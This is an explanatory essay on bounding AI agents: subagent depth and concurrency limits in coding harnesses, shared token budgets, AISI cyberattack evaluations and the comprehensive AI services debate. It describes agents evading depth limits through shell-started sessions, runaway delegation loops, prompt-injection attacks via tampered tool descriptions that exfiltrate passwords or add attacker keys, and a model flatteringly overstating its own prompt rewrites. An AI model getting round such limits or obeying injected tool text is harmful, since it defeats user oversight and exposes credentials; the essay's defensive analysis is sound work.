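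The other reason is speed, since three subagents can study three parts of a program at the same time. OpenAI recommends parallel agents mainly for tasks that involve reading, because several agents editing the same code may make conflicting changes. Subagents use more tokens than a single agent on a similar task, because each makes its own calls to the model.

Nesting lets a subagent start its own subagents. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds. If the reviewer finds 12 problems, a request for one review results in 13 subagents.

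### How quickly the numbers grow

Suppose that the main agent and every subagent above the lowest layer each start *b* subagents, and that there are *d* layers below the main agent. The first layer has *b* subagents. Each of those starts *b* more, so the second layer has *b*², and the lowest has *b* to the power *d*. The total is

```
N = b + b² + ... + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)     for b > 1
```

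If each agent starts *b* = 5 subagents, down to a depth of *d* = 3, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. If each takes 50 turns, one request leads to 7,750 turns, not counting the main agent's own. A limit of 50 turns per subagent would not prevent this, because no subagent exceeds it.

With one layer the total would be 5 subagents and 250 turns, and with five layers 3,905 subagents and 195,250 turns. When *b* is 5, the lowest layer always contains about four-fifths of the subagents, so removing it cuts the work by about 80%.

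Real trees are unlikely to be this regular, since most subagents can finish without delegating. The formula gives the worst case for a given *b* and *d*, and it is a ceiling only if something limits both.

### Claude Code's changing depth limit

Subagents in Claude Code originally could not start their own subagents. Anthropic began allowing this in June 2026 and revised the rules repeatedly over the next two months. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's changelog (2026).

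| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five layers deep |
| 17 June | The five-layer limit also covers foreground subagents |
| 7 July | Agents become less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 19 July | Claude receives an instruction to start subagents only on request |
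| 21 July | The default falls to one layer, and at most 20 subagents can run at once |
| 24 July | The default rises to three layers |
| 7 August | Anthropic removes the limit of 200 |

Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) explained that the five-layer limit was there "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". At first the limit applied only to background subagents, which let the agent that started them carry on working. Foreground subagents, which make that agent wait, had been "spawning unbounded nested chains", according to Anthropic's *v2.1.181*, released a week later.

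Anthropic gave no reason for turning nesting off on 21 July, but the changes around it suggest that agents were delegating too much. Anthropic introduced the limit of 200 to stop "runaway delegation loops", and the limit of 20 to stop a single message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) records an advisory limit, an instruction to start subagents only when a user asks for them. Anthropic added two enforced limits within days of that instruction.

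The reason for restoring three layers is less clear. The same release made Claude Opus 5 the default Opus model, and a better model might delegate more sensibly, but Anthropic does not connect the two changes. Or the stricter rule may have disrupted too many users. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, had listed it as a breaking change and warned people who relied on several layers of subagents. If each agent started five subagents, the three successive defaults would allow 3,905 subagents, then 5, then 155.

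Only one of these rules, the limit of 200, restricted the total number of subagents. With 50 turns each, 200 subagents could take 10,000 turns, however they were arranged. A user could reset the count by typing /clear. Anthropic removed the limit after three weeks so that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new agents. A session can last for days, so a limit low enough to stop a runaway loop early may also block useful work later.

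### How the harness enforces the depth limit

Claude Code starts subagents through a tool called Agent. The harness leaves this tool out at the deepest permitted level of nesting, so a subagent there has to do its work itself and return one summary.

The exception is a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. At the depth limit, a fork still has the Agent tool, but using it produces an error. Keeping the tool probably reduces cost. A fork has the same instructions and tools as the conversation it came from, so its first request can reuse text that the provider has already processed. Removing a tool would prevent that reuse.

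Codex refuses the call instead. OpenAI's code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth* has the harness work out which layer the new agent would be in and compare it with the limit. If the layer is too deep, the model receives the message "Agent depth limit reached. Solve the task yourself." Both methods enforce the limit, but refusing the call uses up a step that withholding the tool would save, in return for letting the agent know why it cannot delegate.

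Users of Claude Code can change the depth limit through an environment variable, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off. Messages between agents cannot change a subagent's configuration, and Claude's file tools need permission to edit a user's settings files. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), when Claude reaches a subagent limit, it does the work directly or asks the user to raise the setting instead of trying again.

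Subagents may also be able to get around the depth limit through the command line. Background subagents keep the tool that runs shell commands, even at the lowest layer, and the command `claude -p` starts a new Claude Code session without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic knows that some sessions start others this way, because in November it added a setting that deals with how such a session is identified. But Anthropic does not say whether the new session inherits the depth of the agent that started it. If the count starts again at zero, the depth limit covers only subagents started through the Agent tool, and the user's permission rules for shell commands have to cover sessions started from the command line.

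### What Claude Code's limits leave open

As of November 2026, Claude Code allows three layers and 20 running subagents by default. If Claude tries to start another through the Agent tool while 20 are running, the attempt fails and Claude gets an error with an instruction not to retry. Claude can start another when one finishes, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total a session can start. If each subagent ran for ten minutes and took 50 turns, a session could run 120 subagents an hour, for a total of 6,000 turns.

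The limit of 20 concurrent subagents makes the tree of 155 slower to complete but does not prevent it. The main agent could start one subagent, which starts one of its own, which then starts five, for a total of seven running subagents. When the five have finished, the next branch can begin, and eventually all 155 will have run without more than seven running at once.

Several kinds of agent also fall outside the limit:

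- Claude Code does not enforce the limit in sessions with ultracode active, a mode that Anthropic groups with its settings for how much effort the model makes.
- A subagent that resumes after finishing takes a place without any check, so resumed subagents can push the number above 20.
- A fork that the user starts by typing /subtask takes a place but is never refused one.
- Agents in workflows and agent teams follow separate limits. For workflows, one of these is only advisory, a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents.

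A developer can give a subagent its own optional turn limit, called maxTurns. When the subagent reaches it, Claude Code returns the output so far, marked as partial. The main agent can then resume the subagent by sending it a message, and the subagent continues with its full history. Anthropic describes this as a new run under the same identifier, so the turn count presumably starts again. If it does, a subagent with a limit of 50 could take 200 turns in total after being resumed three times.

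In this arrangement, when a subagent reaches its turn limit, the main agent decides whether the subagent should continue. The main agent sees the partial output, which it would not have seen if the subagent had kept working. But it may be no better at this decision than most of the controllers in Ramp's experiment.

If the user stops a subagent, Claude Code rejects any message that Claude then sends to it and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled. Only the user can restart it. This rule does not apply to a subagent that stops at maxTurns, so maxTurns does not bound the subagent's work, and a developer who wants a firm limit needs a different one.

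### Codex and OpenClaw

In mid-2026 Codex had the strictest depth limit of the three programs. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default max_depth of 1, which lets the main agent start subagents but stops those subagents from starting more. The default max_threads allowed 6 agent threads to be open at once. OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they specifically needed more, because a broad instruction to delegate could otherwise cause repeated rounds of new agents. It added that the thread limit would still apply to deeper trees but would not remove their "cost and predictability risks". For example, a tree of 155 agents can run with only seven open at once.

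By September, OpenAI no longer listed max_depth among the Codex settings. It still listed a limit on open threads, excluding the main one, and that setting's old name, max_threads, still worked. OpenAI did not explain what happened to the depth limit. Codex may have a fixed limit or none, so a user who needs a depth limit would have to test for one.

OpenAI also let Codex start subagents in more situations. In the earlier version, the user had to ask explicitly, but by September an instruction in a project file could be enough. A user who opens someone else's project may therefore get subagents without asking for them.

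*Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that determines which advisory instruction the model receives about starting subagents. In the default mode, Codex instructs the model not to start subagents unless the user asks. In the proactive mode, Codex allows the model to delegate whenever parallel work would clearly help.

Vaughan blames the proactive mode for using up one user's weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. The user's bug report, from June 2026, mentions simple review tasks, 248 sessions in two days and 632 log entries within one second. Those entries probably don't each represent a separate agent, because their number is far above the thread limit of 6 and exceeds the number of sessions. The report is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's warning about repeated delegation.

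OpenClaw, the program that Shapira and colleagues used for Ash and Flux, allows much deeper trees. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives five layers as both the default and the maximum. Each agent can have up to five active subagents, and up to eight can run at once overall.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, mid-2026 | OpenClaw, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers below the main agent | 3 | 1 | 5 |
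| Subagents at once | 20 in a session | 6 open threads | 8 overall, 5 for each agent |
| Total subagents | No limit | None listed | None listed |
| Limit on each subagent | Optional turn limit | 30 minutes for each worker in a batch | Optional timeout |

OpenClaw's limit of five counts only active subagents, so it isn't equivalent to the *b* in the formula. When one of the five finishes, the agent can start a sixth. Therefore 3,905 is not the maximum for a five-layer tree in OpenClaw, even though both numbers used to calculate it are defaults.

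OpenClaw's timeout applies separately to each subagent run. With the 900 seconds in OpenClaw's example, 155 subagents could run for a combined total of almost 39 hours. The timeout can therefore stop an agent that hangs, but it does not limit the total running time of the tree.

OpenClaw makes it easy to stop a tree of subagents, but someone has to notice the problem first. When a user cancels a subagent, the program also cancels every subagent below it. Typing /stop in the main chat stops the whole tree below that chat.

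### What a depth limit misses

A depth limit works well against one fault, in which an agent passes its whole task to a subagent, which passes it to another, and so on. This was evidently a problem in Claude Code, since Anthropic changed its agents' behaviour in July to make it less common. With a limit of three layers, the third subagent has to do the work itself. But a depth limit doesn't stop an agent from creating a lot of work without going deeper.

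Codex has an experimental tool that reads a table and starts one subagent for each row. A table of 1,000 rows leads to 1,000 subagents, all in the first layer. With six running at once and each taking the full 30 minutes, the batch would last more than 83 hours. In OpenAI's example, the user asks Codex to write the table first, with one row for each component of a program, so the agent determines how many subagents it will start.

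An agent can also start subagents one after another. A main agent might ask for a fix, reject it and start a new subagent to try again, without ever accepting the result. Only one subagent runs at a time, and the tree never has more than one layer. Hou and colleagues found similar loops in ordinary code.

Existing agents can also pass work around in a loop. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can resume another subagent that has finished. If it messages the agent that started it, the harness resumes that agent too. A coder and a reviewer could therefore keep resuming each other, much as Ash and Flux kept answering each other on Discord. Neither limit would end the exchange, because it adds no layers and the harness doesn't check the limit of 20 when agents resume. Anthropic does not report any case of this, and a user watching the panel of running agents might well notice it.

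A limit on the total number of subagents would stop the first two patterns, but it would stop the third only if it also counted resumptions.

### One budget for the whole tree

In all these patterns, the agents must keep calling a model. If every call draws on the same budget, that budget limits their total use whatever the shape of the tree. With a shared budget of 500,000 tokens, 155 subagents can use 500,000 tokens between them, the same total as a single subagent.

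In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) defined settings for a shared token budget in Codex, in a code change titled *add rollout token budget configuration*. It described the budget as shared "across ALL agent threads under 1 rollout", meaning by all the agents in a session. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, the feature arrived in an August test version. Codex already had a token budget, but it applied to a single turn, so a main agent with eight subagents could run under nine separate budgets.

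The harness keeps a single running total. After each reply from a model, it subtracts

```
charge = (tokens written × writing weight) + (tokens read × reading weight)
```

The weights let users count written tokens more heavily, since they cost more. They also greatly affect how many calls a budget allows. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in each call. With a weight of 1 for writing and 0.1 for reading, each call counts as 12,000 tokens, and a budget of 500,000 covers 41 calls. With both weights at 1, each call counts as 102,000, and the same budget runs out during the fifth. Both weights default to 1 in OpenAI's June code change, but in September Vaughan gave 0.1 as the default for reading, so users should set the weights themselves.

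As the budget runs down, the harness sends every agent the number of weighted tokens left in the session. It resends this message after compaction, which may have removed it from the agent's history. The reminders are advisory, but once the budget reaches zero, each agent must stop after its current reply. The session can therefore exceed its budget by one reply per running agent. Ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each would add about 20,000 weighted tokens if written tokens have a weight of 1.

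Vaughan reports that, as of September 2026, Codex had no command to display the balance and sent the reminders only to the models. Users therefore got no warning that might have prompted them to narrow the task or stop a wasteful branch.

Claude Code has a comparable limit in dollars, which a user sets when starting a session. Until 21 July 2026, a fault let background subagents continue after the session had reached that limit; Ishikawa lists the fix. The fault was serious because subagents had run in the background by default since 1 July. Claude Code now refuses to start new subagents at the limit and stops any running in the background. A shared budget needs both a total that includes every agent and a way to stop every agent, and Claude Code had lacked the second.

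A budget for one session does not cover work that continues in another session, or a script that runs without calling a model. A limit on a user or group can cover several sessions. Subagents in Claude Code use the same plan allowance as the main conversation and the user's other sessions, though by default work now continues automatically once the allowance resets. Companies that route requests through Anthropic's gateway can set a spending limit for each developer and, since 31 October, a shared monthly budget for a group. Both apply to every session that goes through the gateway, whichever agent started it.

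### What a shared budget leaves unfinished

When a shared budget runs out, all the agents stop at about the same time, including those that were nearly done. Suppose a session has a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. The main agent uses 20,000 and starts eight subagents, each of which needs 65,000. If they work in parallel at the same rate, each has used 60,000 when the budget runs out, and none has finished. If they work one after another, the same budget is enough for the first seven to finish, and only the eighth is incomplete.

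In both cases the main agent has no tokens left to combine the results. If the subagents were editing a program in parallel, they may leave it with eight half-finished edits. Reminders might help if agents used them to wrap up early, though Ramp's coding agents did not respond to a similar counter.

One subagent can also use up the tokens that the others need. Under a shared budget alone, a subagent stuck rereading a file can keep going until the whole tree has to stop, whereas a separate limit would stop that subagent sooner. The two kinds of limit therefore work better together. In the example with eight subagents, limiting each to 55,000 tokens would leave at least 40,000 for the main agent. None of the eight would finish, but the main agent could collect their work and tell the user what was missing.

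A larger budget is less likely to stop useful work but allows more waste. In Vaughan's example, a review needs about 500,000 tokens. Adding ten final replies and a 20% margin brings the total to 636,000, which Vaughan suggests rounding up to 700,000 or 1,000,000. At the higher figure, a runaway tree of agents could use twice as many tokens as the review needed before the harness stopped it. But the user has chosen the size of that overrun in advance, which the default limits on depth and concurrency do not allow.

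## The AI Security Institute's experiments: what a smaller budget takes away

Anyone who sets a budget for an agent needs to know how much a smaller one would stop it from doing. The best evidence comes from people who test AI models for danger, who want to avoid tight limits because they can make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures, among other things, how well models carry out cyberattacks. In 2026 it gave agents much larger budgets than testers normally allow and recorded how success rose with the number of tokens. The same results show how far success falls at lower limits.

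### How one run tests many limits

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests in which agents had to break into small, self-contained computer systems. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Its partner, the security company Irregular, allowed up to 1,000 turns (passes through the agent loop).

A tester can work out the success rate for every lower limit from a single experiment, because the harness records how many tokens an agent has used when it first succeeds. An agent that succeeds after 12 million tokens would have succeeded under a limit of 20 million and failed under a limit of 10 million. The success rate for any lower limit is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded within that many tokens.

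This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. If the harness shows the agent its limit, the agent may hurry towards a usable answer, as the video agent did after its warnings. The lower limit would then reduce performance less than the curve suggests.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure the exact success rates, though enough to show that they rise with the budget.

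### What a tenfold cut costs

If every doubling adds *g* points, then cutting a budget from *B* tokens to *b* tokens costs

```
loss = g × log2(B / b)
```

Suppose *g* is 5 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. A tenfold cut reverses about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the success rate by about 17 points. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks with 50 million tokens would solve about 43% with 5 million. Five points is a realistic figure for illustration. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

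Under this rule, the first cuts save many tokens and lower the success rate only a little. Going from 50 million tokens to 25 million saves 25 million and lowers the success rate by 5 points. Going from 2 million to 1 million lowers it by the same amount but saves only 1 million. A limit therefore reduces waste much more effectively than it reduces what an agent can do. The rule can't hold everywhere, because a success rate has to stay between 0 and 100%, so the curve must flatten at both ends.

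Irregular suggests choosing a limit by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a low limit costs $2 per attempt and 10% of attempts succeed, so each success costs $20. If a higher limit costs $4 per attempt and 30% succeed, each success costs about $13. If a still higher limit costs $10 per attempt and 40% succeed, the cost per success rises to $25, because failed attempts also cost more. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased on their difficult tasks. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a business, but it leaves out tasks that an agent could solve at a higher cost.

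### Attacks on two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* applies the same method to longer attacks. The simulated targets are a company's network, which takes 32 stages to compromise, and an industrial control system, which takes 7. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so cutting it back to 10 million would reduce performance by up to 37%.

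The choice of model mattered much more than the token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 stages of the company attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. That is an almost sixfold increase over eighteen months of new models, compared with at most a 1.6-fold increase from using ten times the tokens. The industrial system was harder, and even the newest models averaged fewer than two of its seven stages.

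AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later test version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested had completed the company attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. A total limit of 20 million tokens would have prevented those models from completing the attack, but not from carrying out its early stages, in which an intruder may already do damage.

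But the attacker usually sets the budget. AISI points out that raising it requires no particular technical skill, and an average of $10 a run for the smaller tasks would deter few criminals. A limit restrains this kind of misuse only if someone other than the attacker enforces it, such as the company that provides the model.

### Where more tokens stop helping

Cyberattacks might be unusual, so AISI also tested other kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Each model attempted each problem ten times. In five attempts the harness reported whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Agents could submit again in both cases.

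The table compares the budget testers commonly allow with the larger one in the experiment. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
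| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The effect of a limit depends on the work. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times smaller lowered the score by a third of a point. On SWE-Bench Pro, halving the larger budget made almost no difference to the score, but a much lower limit would have reduced it. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The mathematics figure is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

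In the separate cyber tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at its current slope, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. By this measure, the six models in the main experiment had not levelled off on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens either.

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. A programming agent can rerun the tests, and an attacker's agent can see whether it has gained access. A model giving medical advice has nothing to check the advice against, so another million tokens may not help it much.

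Many of the failed attempts were ended by a repetition guard the researchers had added, not by the token budget. A second model stopped a run after three or more answers in a row with the same meaning. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, this guard ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts without feedback, and a higher token limit would not have helped those agents. But on TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback used up the whole budget.

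### One long run or ten short ones

A user who cannot give an agent a longer run may be able to start more runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run on the full budget with ten runs on a tenth of the budget each, and counted the ten as a success if any run was right. Average performance rose on all five benchmarks. The gains were largest on HealthBench (from 50% to 78%) and Humanity's Last Exam (from 42% to 61%), and only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

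On this measure, cutting the limit on each run to a tenth did not reduce performance on average. But the measure is realistic only if someone can recognize the right answer among ten, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for advice to a patient. Long runs also suit the newer models better. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

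In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which starting again becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems whose solutions can be better or worse but never perfect, such as packing shapes into as small a space as possible.

Their yardstick was an agent that starts from nothing each time and keeps its best attempt. If one group has *n* such attempts and another has *m*, all made the same way, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*. The first group therefore beats the second with odds of *n* to *m*, so ten attempts beat one with odds of 10 to 1.

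Several agents at first improved faster than this yardstick within a single run, because they could build on earlier work. After the harness had compacted their history a few times, they improved no faster than the yardstick, and often more slowly. On the packing problem, the researchers' ratings imply that three runs sharing 100 million tokens would beat one long run about 82% of the time and ten short runs about 89% of the time. Limiting each run to about 33 million tokens would therefore have improved the result on this problem, if the user had started two more runs.

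### Long tasks fail first

A tighter limit affects some tasks more than others. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. It did this for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with a lot of variation. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

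Those round figures are best read as rough, because they don't fit the exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI also gives for the relationship. If tokens grow with human time at that rate, a task that takes a person an hour should need at most 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute, not a thousand times as many. AISI has not yet published the full analysis. Under either estimate, a fixed budget runs out on long tasks but still allows a full attempt at short ones.

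AISI expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models at the time, it was about 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger. Cutting the budget by a factor of 20 shortened the horizon by a factor of six or seven.

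### The same limit a year later

A newer model can lose more from a limit and still be less restrained by it. The smaller budget cuts the most capable models' horizon by 12 hours and the other model's by a little over 3. But the most capable models can still do a 2-hour task within that budget, which is three times as long as the longest task the other model can do.

A tight limit made little difference to older models because they wasted most of the extra tokens in a long run, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from errors. Newer models keep making progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solve harder tasks and succeed more consistently, and on four of six benchmarks they also use fewer tokens per solution. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

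AISI kept one set of cyber tests at a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon within that limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, which is close to the reduction caused by the twentyfold cut in tokens. A developer who made such a cut would therefore be back to the original task length about a year later.

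Progress then went faster than the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes under the limit. By the following spring, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, still within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The limit no longer restrained the model on those tasks, though there were only six, all from one field.

A spending limit also loosens as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

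At that rate, a $5 cap would cover results that had cost $65 a year earlier. That is equivalent to a 13-fold budget increase, or about 3.7 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, it would add about 18 points, slightly more than the tenfold cut removed. The estimate comes from science questions, mathematics and games such as chess, and the cost of long agent tasks may fall more slowly. The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly the longer ago models first reached it. Under a token limit, an agent can do more only when models need fewer tokens or do better with the same number, because lower token prices don't change the limit.

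A developer would have to keep lowering the limit to restrain agents by the same amount each year. LangChain and Cursor have instead raised theirs.

### Harm that takes one or two actions

All these experiments measure how much work an agent can complete. A small test in *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a limit that reduces this may not affect how safely the agent behaves. The benchmark has 245 tasks in which an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Each task contains one attack, such as a misleading tool description. The researchers record separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds.

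They varied the step limit for one model, GPT-4.1, on the benchmark's tasks in financial analysis.

| Step limit | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5% | 47.2% |
| 15 | 30.2% | 48.1% |
| 20 | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| 30 | 24.5% | 45.3% |

The benchmark has 53 financial tasks, so the attack success rates work out to 25, 25, 24 and 24 successful attacks (the rate for 15 steps fits 52 tasks, so one result may be missing). Tripling the limit changed the number of successful attacks by one. The difference in completed tasks, 13 against 16, could easily be chance, though the researchers suggest that 10 steps left too little room to plan and that 30 led to redundant reasoning. In their main results, the same model with the same limit of 20 had an attack success rate of 54.7%, so the rate varies more between experiments than between limits.

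The number of steps matters so little because an attack can need very few. In one attack, a user asks about shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a tampered tool description leads the agent to look up Tesla instead, which takes a single tool call. In others, the agent sends a stored password to a stranger or adds an attacker's key to the list of people who may log in. If an attack needs two actions and the agent meets the planted text at step 3, the attack can be over by step 5. A limit of 4 might prevent it, but would also prevent most useful work.

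A step limit helps against attacks that keep an agent working, and against the 32-stage attack on a company network, which takes a long run to complete. For harm that takes one or two actions, the harness has to check each action, for instance by asking a person to approve it before the agent sends money or changes who can log in.

The test covers only one model, from early 2025, and Zong and colleagues don't report how many steps the agents took. If most runs took fewer than 10 steps, none of the four limits would have affected them.

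### A hundred rounds of rewriting

An agent that changes its own instructions might seem to need a step limit more than most, since each change could affect all the later ones. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In each iteration, a model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran 54 of these experiments, each normally limited to 20 iterations.

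The limit made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped by themselves within ten iterations in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o stopped by itself in only one of nine runs, so Stroganov extended one of the other eight runs to 101 iterations to see whether it would eventually stop by itself.

The model kept rewriting the prompt, but its length stayed at about 200 to 300 words. In a typical iteration, about 30% of the prompt's distinct words were new, but the changes were mostly cosmetic. For example, version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". The model described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

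Stroganov then checked whether the rewriting had affected the model's answers. For 20 of the changes, from the first to one near the end, the model answered the same question under the old prompt and the new one. The same model then judged the two answers without knowing which was which, and judged them again in the opposite order. In all 20 cases it changed its choice when the order changed, so it had no real preference for either version. A limit of 20 iterations would have saved 81 iterations, with no loss that this test detected.

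More iterations could also make results worse. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 when it tried to improve itself. In 18 comparisons, the judge preferred the older version 8 times and the newer one 3 times. For that model, a lower limit might have produced better answers.

This is weak evidence about self-improvement in general. Stroganov extended only one run, with a 2024 model that could change its instructions but not its training or tools. The models also judged their own progress, and GPT-4o adopted 96% of its drafts after little testing. The cyber agents could check whether they had broken in, and they were still improving at 50 million tokens. An agent that rewrote its own code and measured each version against a reliable test would be more like them.

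## Long projects carried out in short runs

A token budget or step limit applies to one run, but a project may take hundreds of runs. Developers have put a lot of work into carrying progress from one run to the next, so a short limit no longer confines an agent to small tasks. But there is a serious argument that short, bounded tasks could make even very capable AI safer. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made this argument in 2019, four years before Auto-GPT.

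### A collection of systems with no long-term goal

Research on AI risk had mostly imagined a single, very capable agent that pursues a goal indefinitely. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed many separate systems instead, each of which performs a service such as translating a text or designing a machine part. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

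Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know a good deal about history, engineering and psychology. But the task is only to turn one text into another, and it ends when the translation is finished, however much the translator knows.

This matters because the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that agents with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Even a narrow goal might lead to these subgoals. Drexler recalls the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's remark that turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible chess. Drexler answers that such subgoals bring benefits only later, so a system whose task ends with the next sentence would waste effort by acquiring more computers.

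Developers can also train a system to avoid waste by scoring it on the resources it uses as well as the quality of its work. Any planning that doesn't help with the task then lowers its score. More intensive training makes the system narrower, so it is less able to do other kinds of tasks.

Drexler argues that managing a long project also divides into tasks with an end: asking users what they want, choosing systems, supplying resources, checking quality and making upgrades. A collection of systems can therefore work on a long-term problem without any single system having a long-term goal. He also suggests using fixed copies of a system with no memory of earlier problems, which would make it harder for several systems to cooperate in deceiving people.

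A step limit provides only part of this, because it bounds the time and resources of a run but leaves the objective unchanged. Drexler's translator needs no more time once the text is finished, whereas a coding agent that the harness stops halfway through a repair still has the other half to do. His argument therefore supports a limit of 25 steps for a task that fits into 25 steps, but it supports the same limit much less strongly for a piece of a larger task.

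Drexler writes that following his model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors". He gives the example of a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts, which might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid. Restarting that system every hour would not change its objective.

### Why developers raise the limits

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) in reply to Drexler, after several conversations with him. Ngo agreed that specialized services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

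Some tasks don't divide well. Ngo gives the example of writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, which required him to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would share that work. Divided work also needs an overseer to assign the pieces and combine the results, and Ngo expected that the overseer would need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well the divided version would perform.

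Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

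In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the broader economic argument that people want results rather than advice. For example, they want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. An agent can therefore outcompete a tool that waits for a person to act on its output. An agent can also decide which data to examine and how long to spend on a problem, which should make it better at answering questions too.

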